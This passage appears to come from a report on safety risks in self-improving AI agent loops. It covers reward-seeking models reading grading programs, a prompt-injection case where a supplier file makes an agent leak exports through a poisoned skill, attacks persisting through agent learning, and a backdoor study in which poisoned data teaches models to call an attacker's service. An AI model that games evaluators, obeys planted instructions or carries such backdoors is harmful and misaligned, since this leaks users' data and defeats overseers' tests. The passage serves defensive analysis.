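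Loops that write only skill files do not change the model's weights, so they cannot make the model itself more reward-seeking. A model that already seeks reward could still write skills that suit the evaluator better than the user, or look for the hidden tests. In evaluations designed to reveal reward-seeking, both o3 versions searched for or read the grading program in up to a third of runs. A loop that lets its generator run commands should therefore keep hidden tests out of the generator's reach, for example on a separate machine.

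Reducing the reward whenever a monitor detects gaming can teach the model to game the evaluator in ways the monitor misses. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, instead store what the model learns from each detected attempt in a separate set of weights, and delete those weights after training. In their experiments, this prevented cheating, sometimes including kinds the monitor could not detect, and the models still learned the intended task. They have tested the method only with small models and simple monitors.

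### Poisoned skills and tasks

An attacker can exploit the same lack of protection. Suppose a file from one of the shop's suppliers contains a hidden instruction to send a copy of every export to an outside address "for validation". An agent that follows the instruction once leaks one file. If the agent also writes the step into its cleaning skill, every later agent that loads the skill leaks another file, even after the shop has deleted the supplier's file. The evaluator still passes the skill because it finds 1,160 rows and consistent dates.

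In *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems*, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) review threats of this kind. A prompt attack on an agent that does not learn usually ends with the session, but an agent that learns can write the attack into its memory, tools or weights. The damage can then grow, because poisoned memories may influence which examples the loop selects for training, and a model trained on those examples may be worse at spotting the next attack. A useful but dangerous tool can also survive many rounds because agents keep choosing it.

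The review divides an agent into five parts and a loop into five stages, from setting up the agent to using it. Of the 25 combinations of part and stage, it rates 17 as critical threats with no effective defence and seven as serious threats with inadequate defences. The remaining one has a partial remedy. These ratings are the reviewers' assessments, not measurements.

In the review's experiments, all 40 attacks on Hermes, an open-source agent designed around self-improvement, persisted through its learning process. Hermes's security scanner blocked only one. A scanner is therefore of little use unless it checks what the agent writes for itself as well as what comes in from outside. The persistence rate does not measure how much harm the attacks did.

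The effects of poisoned training examples are harder to remove than a poisoned skill file. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, Zhang (2026) used poisoned examples to teach Qwen3-8B and Claude Haiku 4.5 to ask an attacker's online service for answers. After this first stage, the hidden behaviour appeared in at most 0.2% of cases, so a test would probably have missed it.

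Zhang then ran ordinary reinforcement learning with clean data and an unchanged reward. The service always returned correct answers, so calling it earned more reward than the model's own attempts. The rate of calling it rose to between 40% and 98% on inputs like those in training, and to between 13% and 30% on held-out ones. An accurate evaluator did not prevent this, because the answers it rewarded were correct. The service's replies could also be used to plant biases, such as a preference for a brand, that remained even when the model no longer called it.

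Standard safety filters missed the attack, and when language models searched for signs of it, only 4.5% of their alarms were correct. Zhang recommends watching what a model does during and after training. A log of every outside service the model contacted would have been more informative than its test scores, and a harness that allows only approved addresses should block this particular attack.

Shao and colleagues include similar controls in their checklist for developers. They recommend running agent-written code in isolation, logging every change the agent makes to itself, keeping a known safe version to return to, and testing each update for safety before release. They did not measure how well these controls work together. The safety tests would address the original gap most directly, as long as the loop uses them to block bad updates and does not train on them. If a safety score became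 part of the reward, a reward-seeking model might learn where its developers test for safety rather than how to be safe.
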